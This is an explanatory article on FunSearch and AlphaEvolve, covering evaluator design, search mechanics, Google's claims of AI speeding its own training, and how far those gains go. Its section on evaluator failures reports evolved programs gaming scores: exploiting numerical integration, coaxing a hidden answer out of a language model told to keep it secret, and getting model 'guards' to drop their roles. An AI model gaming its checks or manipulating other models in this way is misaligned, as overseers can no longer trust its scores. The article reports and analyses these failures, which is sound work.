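# Evaluator-driven evolutionary search as a way for AI to improve AI: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the size of their gains

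## What evaluator-driven search is, and what is claimed for it

Evaluator-driven evolutionary search is a method of finding better computer programs by trial and selection. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, proposes many versions of a program. A second program, the evaluator, runs each version and returns one or more scores without human judgment. The better versions then go back to the model as starting material for another round. Google DeepMind built FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which both work this way. Some of the programs AlphaEvolve found now run in Google's data centres and in the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gemini also writes the programs inside AlphaEvolve, so this is a small case of AI helping to build AI.

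The method depends on solutions being easier to check than to find. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, and they restrict themselves to problems that are "easy to evaluate" but hard to solve. For example, it is difficult to pack a lorry well, but easy to count the boxes that didn't fit. When a computer can do the checking, it matters much less that language models often produce confident nonsense, as long as the evaluator can reject it with little computation and the model occasionally writes something good.

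### A small example

One problem that Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave FunSearch is online bin packing. Items arrive one at a time and each must go into a box straight away. The boxes all hold the same amount, and the aim is to use as few as possible. A person writes the fixed part of the program, which opens a new box only when no open box has room for the item. When several open boxes have room, a short function scores each of them, and the item goes to the box with the highest score, or to the oldest if there is a tie. The language model may rewrite only this function, which is a *heuristic*, a simple rule that gives good answers quickly without guaranteeing the best one.

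The starting version gives every box the same number. Suppose items of 5, 6, 4 and 5 units arrive. The 5 goes in the first box. The 6 does not fit there, so it goes in a second. The 4 fits in either box, and because they are tied it goes in the first, which now has 1 unit of room left. The last 5 fits in neither and needs a third box. The evaluator runs this process, counts three boxes and returns a score of −3, which is negative because the search looks for high scores.

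The language model then receives this function with a request to improve it. One reply is a function that prefers the box with the least room left. This time the 4 goes into the second box and fills it, the last 5 fills the first, and the score is −2. The four items add up to 20 units, so no function could do better. Another reply crashes, and the evaluator discards it. Programs like these, which the model proposes during the search, are called *candidates*.

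The remaining component is a store of working candidates and their scores. The next request to the model includes a few programs from the store, mostly high-scoring ones, and asks for a better one. Repeatedly altering the better-scoring candidates and keeping the improvements is called *evolutionary search*. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study that applied AlphaEvolve to mathematics, compares it to natural selection, with the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the "fitness function". The comparison fits, except that the search does not change the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a frozen model, so all the progress was in the stored programs.

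A real search can involve thousands of candidates. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes engineers at the financial company Klarna whose search went through nearly 6,000 in three weeks. The user supplies an evaluator and a seed program with the parts open to change marked. The evaluator has to cover everything the user cares about, because the search responds to nothing else.

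The toy example also shows how a good score can mislead. Suppose the items arrive in a different sequence: 5, 6, 3, 4, 2. The original function, which treats all boxes alike, puts the 3 in the first box, the 4 in the second and the 2 in the first, so it uses two boxes. The "improved" function puts the 3 in the second box and the 4 in the first, which leaves no room for the 2, so it needs a third box. A search that tested functions only on the earlier sequence would have counted the second function as an improvement. The usual protection is a *held-out set*, test cases kept out of the search and used afterwards to check whether a result generalises.

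*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on the system, treats job scheduling in Google's data centres as a bin-packing problem in which each box has two limits instead of one. The boxes are machines with limited processing power and memory, and the items are computing jobs. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept more jobs even if some of its processors are idle, and this unusable capacity is called *stranded resources*. AlphaEvolve's scheduling heuristic recovers some of it, on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity by Google's own measurement.

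Another kind of target is a *kernel*, a small, heavily used program that performs one operation on an AI chip. The most important operation here is matrix multiplication, the arithmetic on large grids of numbers that language models perform many times during training. A kernel's score is how long it takes to run.

### The dates

Romera-Paredes and colleagues published FunSearch on 14 December 2023. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025, and the white paper is dated 16 May. The data-centre heuristic that AlphaEvolve found had by then been "in production for over a year", so it went live no later than about May 2024, five months or less after the FunSearch paper. A one-year report, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), followed on 7 May 2026 and described the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure. AlphaEvolve became generally available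 on Google Cloud on 9 July 2026, after a private preview with customers. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now lists FunSearch as "legacy".

### What Google claims

In its 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with making AI training more efficient, "including training the large language models underlying AlphaEvolve itself". Novikov and colleagues go slightly further and say that in this case Gemini "optimizes its own training process", a phrase that could easily be taken to mean more than what happened.

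Google engineers picked one matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel cuts a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, proposed heuristics for choosing the tiles, and the evaluator timed each one on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google put the best heuristic into production, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to the white paper.

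"Its own" is accurate only if "Gemini" means the whole family of models, because Gemini 2.0 had to exist before it could propose anything and so cannot have shortened the run that produced it. Novikov and colleagues do write elsewhere of gains for "future versions" of the underlying models. The change also did not make any Gemini model more capable. A tiling heuristic alters how the chip divides up the arithmetic but not the mathematical operation, so Google gets essentially the same model sooner and for less money. People chose the kernel, built the test and decided to deploy the change.

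The algorithms that AlphaEvolve has delivered do not improve themselves. The scheduling heuristic, for example, is a fixed formula that computes one number from four, and it stays the same unless someone replaces it. Some of the company's other language is looser on this point. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads science at Google DeepMind, has written of bringing "the power of self-improving algorithms" to more problems, and the one-year report describes future algorithms that "learn, evolve and optimize themselves".

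*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, makes a similar distinction. It counts agents as self-evolving only if they update their own parts and work better as a result. It excludes AlphaEvolve's search because that search optimises programs for a task. This seems right for the search itself. The kernel is a harder case because it is part of the system that trains the agent's model, but making training cheaper does not by itself make the agent better.

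### A loop that exists and a loop that accelerates

Arguments about AlphaEvolve are often about whether "the loop" is closed, but people mean different things by this. For Romera-Paredes and colleagues, the loop closes whenever a scored program returns to FunSearch's store, which happens constantly and is not evidence about AI development. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) uses a much stricter standard. It reports, citing Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, that AI agents already control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and run experiments with it on their own. It still describes the loop as open, because no automatic process produces the next Gemini at the push of a button.

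Google's claim falls between these senses. Something Gemini produced was used in making Gemini, with people involved at several steps. In that sense the loop exists, and according to Google it has existed since at least May 2025.

A closed loop does not necessarily *accelerate*. Suppose a faster kernel cuts a training run from 100 days to 95. Every later run of the same size also takes 95 days, which may save the company a great deal of money. But if the search for the next improvement goes no better than it would have without the faster kernel, this is a *one-off gain*, meaning that performance rises once and later improvements are no larger as a result.

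The loop can accelerate only if the first gain causes further gains. The *feedback factor*, f, is the size of the further gain as a fraction of the first. If the first gain is 1 unit, it causes f more, which causes f² more, and so on. The total is 1 + f + f² + …, which equals 1/(1 − f) when f is below 1. With f = 0.2 the total is 1.25 units, and with f = 0.5 it is 2. At f = 1 every round adds as much as the one before, so the total has no limit, and above 1 each round adds more than the last. So "AI is improving AI" can be true both of a process that adds a little to a single gain and then stops and of one whose gains keep growing.

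f could be above zero because training that takes less compute could leave more for experiments or a larger model, and a better model might write better candidates. Romera-Paredes and colleagues observed that FunSearch's results were "not too sensitive" to the choice of language model, but Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better as its underlying model improves. They also describe the gains so far as "moderate" and the feedback loops as taking months, an assessment that carries weight because they have the most reason to be proud of the result.

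Others at the company sound more confident. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports a September 2026 interview in which Logan Kilpatrick, of Google DeepMind's technical staff, says the feedback loop is beginning to show. His evidence includes Gemini versions released a few weeks apart. But a company can release models faster because it hired more people, bought more chips or decided to ship smaller updates, so release dates alone aren't enough to estimate f.

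### What a judge of the claim has to establish

Four questions determine how much weight a claim of this kind deserves. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can leave nothing to measure for the later ones.

A high score is good evidence that a result is correct only if the evaluator is reliable. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes candidates that raised their score by returning an unexpected type of data, which the evaluation function wrongly rewarded. It also describes searches whose scores rose gradually by chance, without real progress. The packing function that won on four items and lost on five is a milder example of the same problem.

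An improvement found during a search may not be due to the search. "Prefer the box with the least room to spare" is a textbook rule called best fit. A language model that proposes it has very probably recalled it, and a single request might have been enough. An engineer with a conventional tuning tool might also have found it. For some problems the older tools are better. Google Cloud's documentation describes AlphaEvolve as unsuitable for linear programming (choosing the best mix of quantities under simple proportional constraints), because existing algorithms give exact solutions. The credit due to the search is the difference between what it found and what the best simpler alternative would have found, which is usually smaller than the headline gain.

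Speeding up one part of a job can save no more than that part's share of the total time, a limit known as *Amdahl's law*. If the part takes a share p of the time and now runs s times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction p(1 − 1/s). Doubling the speed of a part that takes a tenth of the time saves 5%, and making it instantaneous would save 10%. A large percentage for a kernel and a small one for the training run can therefore both be accurate, but only the figure for the training run describes the effect on AI development.

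Whether one gain enlarges the next is the question about f, and it needs a kind of evidence that the other three questions do not. Timing the kernel before and after the change can't supply that evidence, however carefully it is done. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* sets a usable standard for its own field, which is to compare the updated agent with the previous one under comparable conditions. For AlphaEvolve, that would mean running the next search twice with the same people and targets, once with the resources freed by the first gain and once without them, and measuring how much more the search finds with those resources.

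## Writing the evaluator

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluator. The description only guides the language model, and the starting program can be as simple as a one-line function that always returns the same value. The evaluator matters much more, and AlphaEvolve cannot change it, so a mistake in it remains until a person notices.

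### The scoring function

Novikov and colleagues usually write the evaluator as a Python function, which can be very short for a mathematical problem. If the user wants the largest possible network with a certain property, the function runs the candidate, checks that the resulting network has the property, and returns the network's size.

A score can be accurate and still fail to guide the search. One problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch, would not improve if a candidate moved two cylinders from far apart to almost touching. Cylinders of radius 1 touch when their centre lines are exactly 2 apart, so the researchers instead gave each pair a penalty that grew as this distance moved away from 2. Every small step in the right direction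 then improved the score. Within two hours, the search found a configuration with a total penalty of around 10⁻²³, close enough to zero to serve as the starting point for a rigorous proof.

An evaluator can also give each candidate several scores. Google's engineers, for example, wanted AlphaEvolve to reduce both the area and the power use of a chip circuit. Novikov and colleagues find that extra scores often help even when the user cares about only one of them. They suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that programs that do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, so the language model sees more varied examples. But when two candidates each win on a different score, a person has to choose between them.

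Some qualities, such as whether a program is simple, are hard to measure with code. AlphaEvolve can use a separate language model to grade these qualities, then add the grades to the other scores or use them to discard candidates. This is convenient but brings back some of the unreliability that the evaluator was supposed to remove.

Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. A program cannot mix chemicals or ask patients how they feel, so the paper concentrates on mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems. The limit applies to part of AI development too. A program can time a kernel, or train a small model and count its errors, but it can't judge whether a research question is worth asking.

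### What a test costs

Nearly every candidate goes through at least part of the evaluator, so the total compute needed for testing depends on the compute per test and the number of candidates. FunSearch went through millions of candidates, so each test could take no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can manage with thousands, so its tests can take much longer. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, where a compute-hour is roughly one processor working for an hour. This amount is feasible rather than typical, since some evaluators finish in seconds.

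Allowing more computing time per candidate does not necessarily increase the total. A million candidates at 20 minutes each take about 333,000 hours, while 3,000 candidates at 100 hours each take 300,000.

Slow tests also delay the search. A test of 100 compute-hours takes more than four days on a single processor, so a three-week search could make only five successive improvements. Splitting the test across many machines shortens the wait, and is often easy. For instance, if a test starts the same algorithm from a hundred random positions, each start can run on a different machine.

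Another way to reduce compute is to test in stages. Each new candidate first runs on a small case, which catches programs that don't work, and moves on to harder cases only while its results are promising. Suppose a full test takes 100 compute-hours and there are 1,000 candidates. Testing them all in full would take 100,000 compute-hours. If a one-hour first stage eliminates 90% of them, the total falls to 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000.

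The early stages can eliminate good candidates too. A packing rule that keeps space free for large items might score poorly with 20 items and very well with 20,000. A first stage that uses 20 items would discard that rule before it reached the larger test. The quick test therefore helps determine what counts as a good solution, even if the user thinks of it only as a filter.

Evaluators also trade speed against accuracy. For a problem about the behaviour of waves, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* tried both a fast checker that used ordinary rounded decimals and a slower one that used exact fractions. It calls the fast one "leaky" because rounding can let a wrong answer through. One compromise is to search with the fast checker and then test the winner more strictly. For a problem about polynomials, the paper's evaluator sampled each curve at a limited number of points during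 the search, and the researchers re-checked the finished results with a finer sample.

### Keeping the winner correct

A program can be fast because it gives the wrong answer. Novikov and colleagues guarded against this in four ways, depending on the task.

An exact check is the strongest of these where it is available. One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find ways of multiplying matrices that use fewer individual multiplications. Each method can be written as a table of numbers that must combine to reproduce a known target. Numerical searches tend to produce values like 0.4999, so the evaluator rounds each entry to the nearest whole or half number and checks whether the rounded table reproduces the target exactly. For general mathematical statements, the equivalent is a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaProof,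 another Google DeepMind system, wrote a Lean proof for one of AlphaEvolve's constructions in three dimensions. The four-dimensional version was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check that proof by hand.

Even an exact check does not show that an answer is the best one or that it is useful. A method with fewer multiplications can run more slowly on a real chip, for example if it moves more data. A Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, which may differ slightly from the intended one.

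Engineers can sometimes set up the task so that every candidate is correct "by construction", as Novikov and colleagues call it. The tiling heuristic for the Gemini kernel leaves the multiplication itself unchanged, and candidates for the data-centre scheduler only ranked machines that could already run the job. This removes the need to check each candidate's output for correctness, but a candidate can still perform badly. A bad ranking would still put every job on a machine that can run it, but could waste a lot of the data centre's capacity.

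For the attention kernel, a heavily used piece of compiled code, the evaluator compared each modified version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Random tests catch common faults but often miss rare ones. A fault that affects one input in a million has a 99% chance of going undetected in 10,000 random tests. The guarantee of correctness therefore depends on how well the experts read the code. They see only the final version, and by then the search may have spent days building on a candidate with a rare fault.

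Chip designs need more caution because a circuit can't be changed once the chip is made. Novikov and colleagues required the modified circuit to pass hardware verification, which tests whether it still performs the same function as the original, and the chip's designers also approved the change. This check would not catch a mistake that was already in the original. It also doesn't show that the change is worth making, and in this case other design tools found the same saving independently.

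### Borg, from simulator to fleet

Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, is an example of the whole process from the first score to a measured gain. When a job arrives, Borg finds the available machines that have room for it. A heuristic then scores each one, and Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, while also taking other objectives into account. AlphaEvolve changed only the heuristic, starting from the one Google was already using.

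The heuristic that came out of the search takes four numbers: the processors (CPUs) and memory that the job needs, and the CPUs and memory that the machine has free. Let c be the share of the machine's free CPUs that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. Then:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3.00. Machine B has 8 CPUs and 10 GB free, so c is 0.25, m is 0.8 and the score is −(0.25 + 0.8 + 3.2 + 0.3125) = −4.56. Machine A has the higher score, so it gets the job. It will have 2 CPUs and 8 GB left, exactly enough for another job of the same kind. Machine B would have had 6 CPUs but only 2 GB left, and most of those CPUs would go unused unless jobs arrived that needed very little memory.

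Most of the difference between the two machines comes from the last two terms, which measure imbalance. Their sum is 2 when the job takes the same share of both resources, and it grows as the shares move apart.

The first two terms lower the score when the job would use much of a machine's free capacity, so machines with more room score higher. A machine with 2 CPUs and 8 GB free, which the job would fill exactly, scores −4.00, but one with 16 CPUs and 64 GB free scores −2.25. This is nearly the opposite of best fit. It is not clear from the formula why this suits Google, but Novikov and colleagues describe the formula as tailored to the company's workloads and capacity.

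Google chose AlphaEvolve's code over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the scheduling decisions. According to Novikov and colleagues, the code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy.

Testing thousands of candidates on live data centres would have been slow and risky, so the evaluator was a simulator that scored each candidate on historical snapshots of the jobs and machines across Google's fleet. After the search, the new heuristic beat the one in production on held-out recent workloads, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and gave the average of 0.7%.

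The held-out workloads would not expose a fault in the simulator, because the fault could make the formula look better than it is on old and new workloads alike. Only the measurements on real machines could expose it, so they are the best evidence in this case. But Novikov and colleagues report the average without a range or enough detail for an outsider to check it.

The 0.7% gain is also limited evidence about AI development, because the formula has terms for CPUs and memory but none for AI chips, which do most of the computation in training a model like Gemini. Spare CPUs and memory help an AI company with tasks such as preparing data, but a 0.7% gain in them is not evidence that Google can train 0.7% more.

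### How evaluators fail

A search can often find a flaw in the score more easily than a good solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this the "cheating phenomenon", although it can happen without any intent to cheat.

The first problem the team tried was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible, in a certain sense, with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the areas involved by numerical integration, calculating the function at many points and adding up the results. This works for smooth functions, but the search could propose any function, and it always ended up with extremely irregular ones that the integration measured wrongly, which led to impossibly high scores. For example, the integration misses a tall spike that falls between two of the points. For similar problems the team later allowed only step functions, which stay flat across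 each of a fixed number of intervals, and the search then improved on several published results.

A gap in a score's logic can do the same damage without any numerical error. In another problem, the goal was to find how few triangles (three points all linked to one another) a network of points and links can contain at each density of links. A network with enough links must contain some triangles. Each candidate supplied 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network as a dot, with link density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical axis, joined the dots with straight lines, and gave higher scores for smaller areas under the lines.

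Real networks can achieve the values at the dots, but not those on the straight lines between them. A large network with half of all possible links can have almost no triangles, and one with two-thirds of the links can have as few as 22% of all possible triangles. A straight line between these two dots passes through 13.3% at a link density of 60%. The true minimum there is 14.2%, because the real curve bulges upwards between the dots. The search found sets of dots whose connecting lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, so the total area under the lines came out smaller than the proven minimum.

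The researchers fixed this by replacing the straight lines with a limit they could prove. When the density of links rises, the minimum density of triangles cannot fall and can rise by at most three times as much. The search then converged on the correct curve.

They noticed the mistake because mathematicians had already proved the right answer. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the record would have looked like a discovery. Most engineering problems are open, since nobody knows the fastest possible kernel or the best possible schedule. An engineer therefore can't rely on a wrong score looking impossible, and has to check the winning solution by something other than its score.

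A language model inside the evaluator can also be exploited. In one experiment, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking simple questions of a cheap language model that had access to the answer. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but certain questions made it do so, and the highest-scoring programs became those that extracted the answer fastest. The researchers then restricted the model's replies to "yes" or "no". This stopped the leak, but the model often answered incorrectly, so the scores were noisy.

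A second experiment used a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played the guards who answer questions. A program with a perfect strategy should have won $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the guards misunderstood complicated questions. The search eventually reached $110 with a program whose messages got the guards to abandon their roles, so it was no longer solving the intended puzzle. A program could exploit the optional grades for simplicity in a similar way, particularly if a cheap model gives them.

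Other evaluators measure the right thing on too narrow a set of cases. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a square grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. The researchers wanted a method that worked for every grid size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. In a problem about sums and products of sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve seemed to beat a known limit on growth. The researchers concluded that this apparent gain came from the modest set sizes they had tested and would not matter for very large sets.

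A simulator can become less accurate as conditions change. The Borg simulator replayed past workloads, and the formula it tested is fixed. If Google's jobs came to need more memory, or its new machines had a different balance of CPUs and memory, the formula could lose its advantage while a simulator using old data still showed one. Novikov and colleagues report no such problem, and their fleet measurements agreed with the simulator. But such measurements hold for the conditions at the time, so a company has to repeat them if it wants to keep claiming the gain.

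A surprising score can also be correct, and the person's expectation wrong. In one problem about polynomials, the mathematicians expected the search to rule out everything beyond a certain boundary, but it kept failing to rule out a small strip. When they looked at the polynomials it had found, they realised they had overlooked the consequences of one of their own conditions. They corrected the boundary, and another mathematician later proved the corrected version.

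### Finding the right goal

Much of the work of writing an evaluator is deciding what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that Google DeepMind's own experts spent considerable effort over many months discovering the goals and constraints that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They usually had a clear objective at the start but lacked a version of it that the search could make progress on.

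One of their examples is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. The experts found that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked for a search program with a time limit, and let it improve the positions and the search method together, than when they made the more natural request for a list of positions. A mathematician who didn't know this could write a correct evaluator and still get a poor result.

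The team used what it had learned to build an assistant that drafts the evaluator and the starting program from a description. Users can then try the draft on a small scale, and a second AI agent looks for known loopholes before the compute-intensive search begins. In internal tests, both the users' descriptions and the assistant's drafts were sometimes wrong at first.

Outside users also went through many versions. In the study, 11 mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or more than two a day each. Some were variants of earlier ones, and the researchers conclude that people often discover what they want by experimenting. The researchers also designed the interface that supports this way of working, so they had some reason to find it important, but the number of experiments is hard to explain if the mathematicians knew exactly what to ask for from the start.

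*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a much shorter setup time, averaging no more than a few hours per problem. The researchers spent hours on one problem about routing in communication networks, and they say a traditional approach would have taken weeks. Both accounts could be right if learning to pose problems to the system takes months and each problem after that takes hours. The mathematicians say that they got better with practice, and that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it.

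Mathematics is also an easy case, because the goal is usually clear before anyone writes code. For a data centre, someone has to decide how to weigh recovered capacity against, say, delays to some jobs. Faster chips and cheaper training do little to shorten that kind of work. It will limit how much one gain can speed up the next unless AI does more of it. So far, people have had to correct the assistant's drafts.

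## Running the search: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve step by step

Once the evaluator works, the search can run for days without human help. FunSearch is the simpler system, and AlphaEvolve kept its basic structure.

### How FunSearch works

FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. In the version with eight coordinates, each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The aim is to choose as many points as possible without choosing three on the same line. Three points lie on a line if their values add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. With two coordinates there are nine points, and the largest possible set has four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) would complete a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

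As in the bin-packing example, a person writes the fixed part of the program, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the skeleton. The skeleton gives every point a priority, then repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that calculates the priorities. At first, this function gives every point the same priority. If the skeleton takes tied points in counting order, the result is the 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. A better function changes the order, so a few lines of code can describe a set of hundreds of points.

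To write a prompt, FunSearch takes two programs from its store and sorts them by score. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, then adds the first line of an empty version 2. Codey, a Google language model for code, fills in the rest. With two programs in the prompt, the model can combine their ideas or continue a trend from one to the other. FunSearch generates four completions of each prompt. For cap sets, the evaluator stops any program that runs for more than 30 seconds or uses more than 2 GB of memory.

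A search that always built on its single best program would soon produce little except small variations of it. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate populations, called *islands*. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and the new programs go back to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island, so that stuck islands get a better program to build on.

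Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test. It chooses a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island gains 30,000 programs, and then returns to 0.1. If the score is the size of the cap set, one extra point makes a group e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely to be chosen, even at the highest temperature. FunSearch then builds almost entirely on each island's best group, so most of the variety must come from differences between islands.

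A typical FunSearch experiment uses around a million samples from the model. Fifteen copies of the model write programs while about 150 ordinary processors test them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating one of their experiments, with two million programs, would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud. They assume 160 processors test the programs, which allows an average of at most 14 seconds per program.

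### Cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, compared with a previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, there is about a 75% chance that ten runs would all fall short. If each run cost about as much as the estimate above, the 140 runs would have cost over $100,000. The result itself is not in doubt, because a computer can easily check that no three of the 512 points are on a line. But reporting only the best run would give a very misleading idea of what to expect from one run.

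The researchers also used FunSearch to study how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. The largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points, and mathematicians know only that C lies between two bounds. FunSearch raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. Restricting the search to symmetric solutions raised the bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the improvement came after people had read the code and changed the search.

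Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted and that its contribution to mathematics was not unusually great. The size of the gain partly supports him. The upper bound on C is 2.756, so FunSearch and its users closed only about 0.4% of the gap between the lower and upper bounds. However, Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe this as the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years.

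Online bin packing is closer to the engineering problems that Google later gave AlphaEvolve. The search started from best fit, the rule that puts each item in the fullest box that has room for it. The researchers compared the evolved rules with best fit and with first fit, which uses the first box that has room. They tested all the rules on four standard collections of problems, OR1 to OR4, and on items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a statistical pattern common in real scheduling. Each figure is the percentage by which a rule exceeded a theoretical minimum number of boxes, which rules that must place items as they arrive generally can't reach.

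| Test | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For the OR collections, FunSearch trained only on generated problems of the same size as those in OR1, yet its advantage grew on larger problems. The evolved rules put an item in the fullest suitable box only if it fits very tightly. Suppose an item of 8 units arrives and the fullest box that can hold it has 10 units left. Best fit would put it there, leaving a gap of 2 units that may never be filled. The evolved rules would usually choose a box with more room, so that the remaining space is still useful.

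These results are much more repeatable than the cap set record. All ten runs on the Weibull problems beat both standard rules. The average excess was 0.44% with 10,000 items, so the 0.32% in the table is somewhat better than a typical run. But first fit and best fit are simple textbook rules, so beating them does not show that FunSearch would beat a rule an expert designed for these item sizes.

### Which parts of FunSearch mattered

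Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran an *ablation* test on FunSearch, removing one part at a time. The task was to build a collection of 3,003 vectors that mathematicians can use to combine small cap sets into large ones. The full system succeeded in 2 of 5 runs, and a version with one earlier program in the prompt instead of two succeeded in 1. Versions without the skeleton, without islands, or without evolution (where the model always got the original prompt) never succeeded. Five runs are too few to show whether the full system is better than the one-program version. The average scores are more informative, and they fell most when the skeleton or evolution was removed.

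The researchers also replaced the language model with random changes to the code. After more than 50 million programs, no run came closer than 240 vectors to the target. The researchers had adjusted the random changes to be able to reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had left out. A language model has already learned common ways of writing code, so nobody has to list them in advance. The random changes still did better than the researchers expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the selection process account for much of FunSearch's performance.

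### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. AlphaEvolve begins each cycle by taking one program from its store to modify, called the *parent*, and a few others as *inspirations*.

AlphaEvolve then builds a prompt from these programs and their scores. In the example, an older program classifies 79.6% of the images correctly and the parent 86.2%. Users can also add instructions, equations or whole research papers to the prompt. Some of the wording can vary at random between prompts to encourage different replies.

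The model replies with an explanation and one or more edits. Each edit contains a piece of the parent's code, copied exactly, and the code that should replace it. In the example, the first edit replaces three blocks of the neural network with six. Another changes the training method to one that discourages very large values in the network. This format saves the model from repeating hundreds of unchanged lines. For very short programs, or when a complete rewrite makes more sense, AlphaEvolve can ask for the full code instead.

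AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the edited program. For this program, that means training the network and testing it on images. AlphaEvolve then adds the new program and its scores to the store. Many of these cycles run at once. The system is designed to test as many ideas as possible within its compute budget, even if that delays some of them.

Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's store was inspired by a combination of islands and *MAP-Elites*, a method that sorts programs by chosen features and keeps the best one of each kind. They do not say which features the store uses. If a user sorted packing programs by length and speed, for example, a short, fast program that uses 300 boxes would replace a short, fast one that uses 310. A long, slow program that uses 305 boxes would also stay, because it is the best long, slow one. A store that kept only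 the highest scores might discard it, even if it contained an idea that would improve the shorter program.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve its prompts. A language model suggests new instructions and background information, which AlphaEvolve stores separately and evolves alongside the programs. The white paper does not explain how it scores a prompt. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira et al., 2025) describes an open-source system with a similar feature, in which a prompt's score is the score of the best program it has produced. A prompt that leads to one excellent program and many bad ones therefore scores well, which is reasonable when the user needs only one good program.

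AlphaEvolve uses two models to write code. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster, so it can supply many ideas for the search to choose from. Gemini 2.0 Pro is more capable and occasionally supplies a better idea, which can help when Flash's attempts stop producing improvements.

### From millions of samples to thousands

Novikov and colleagues list the main differences between the two systems, which come to the following.

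| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines or AI chips |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | The best available, with a benefit from better ones |
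| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background |
| Goals | One score | Several scores |

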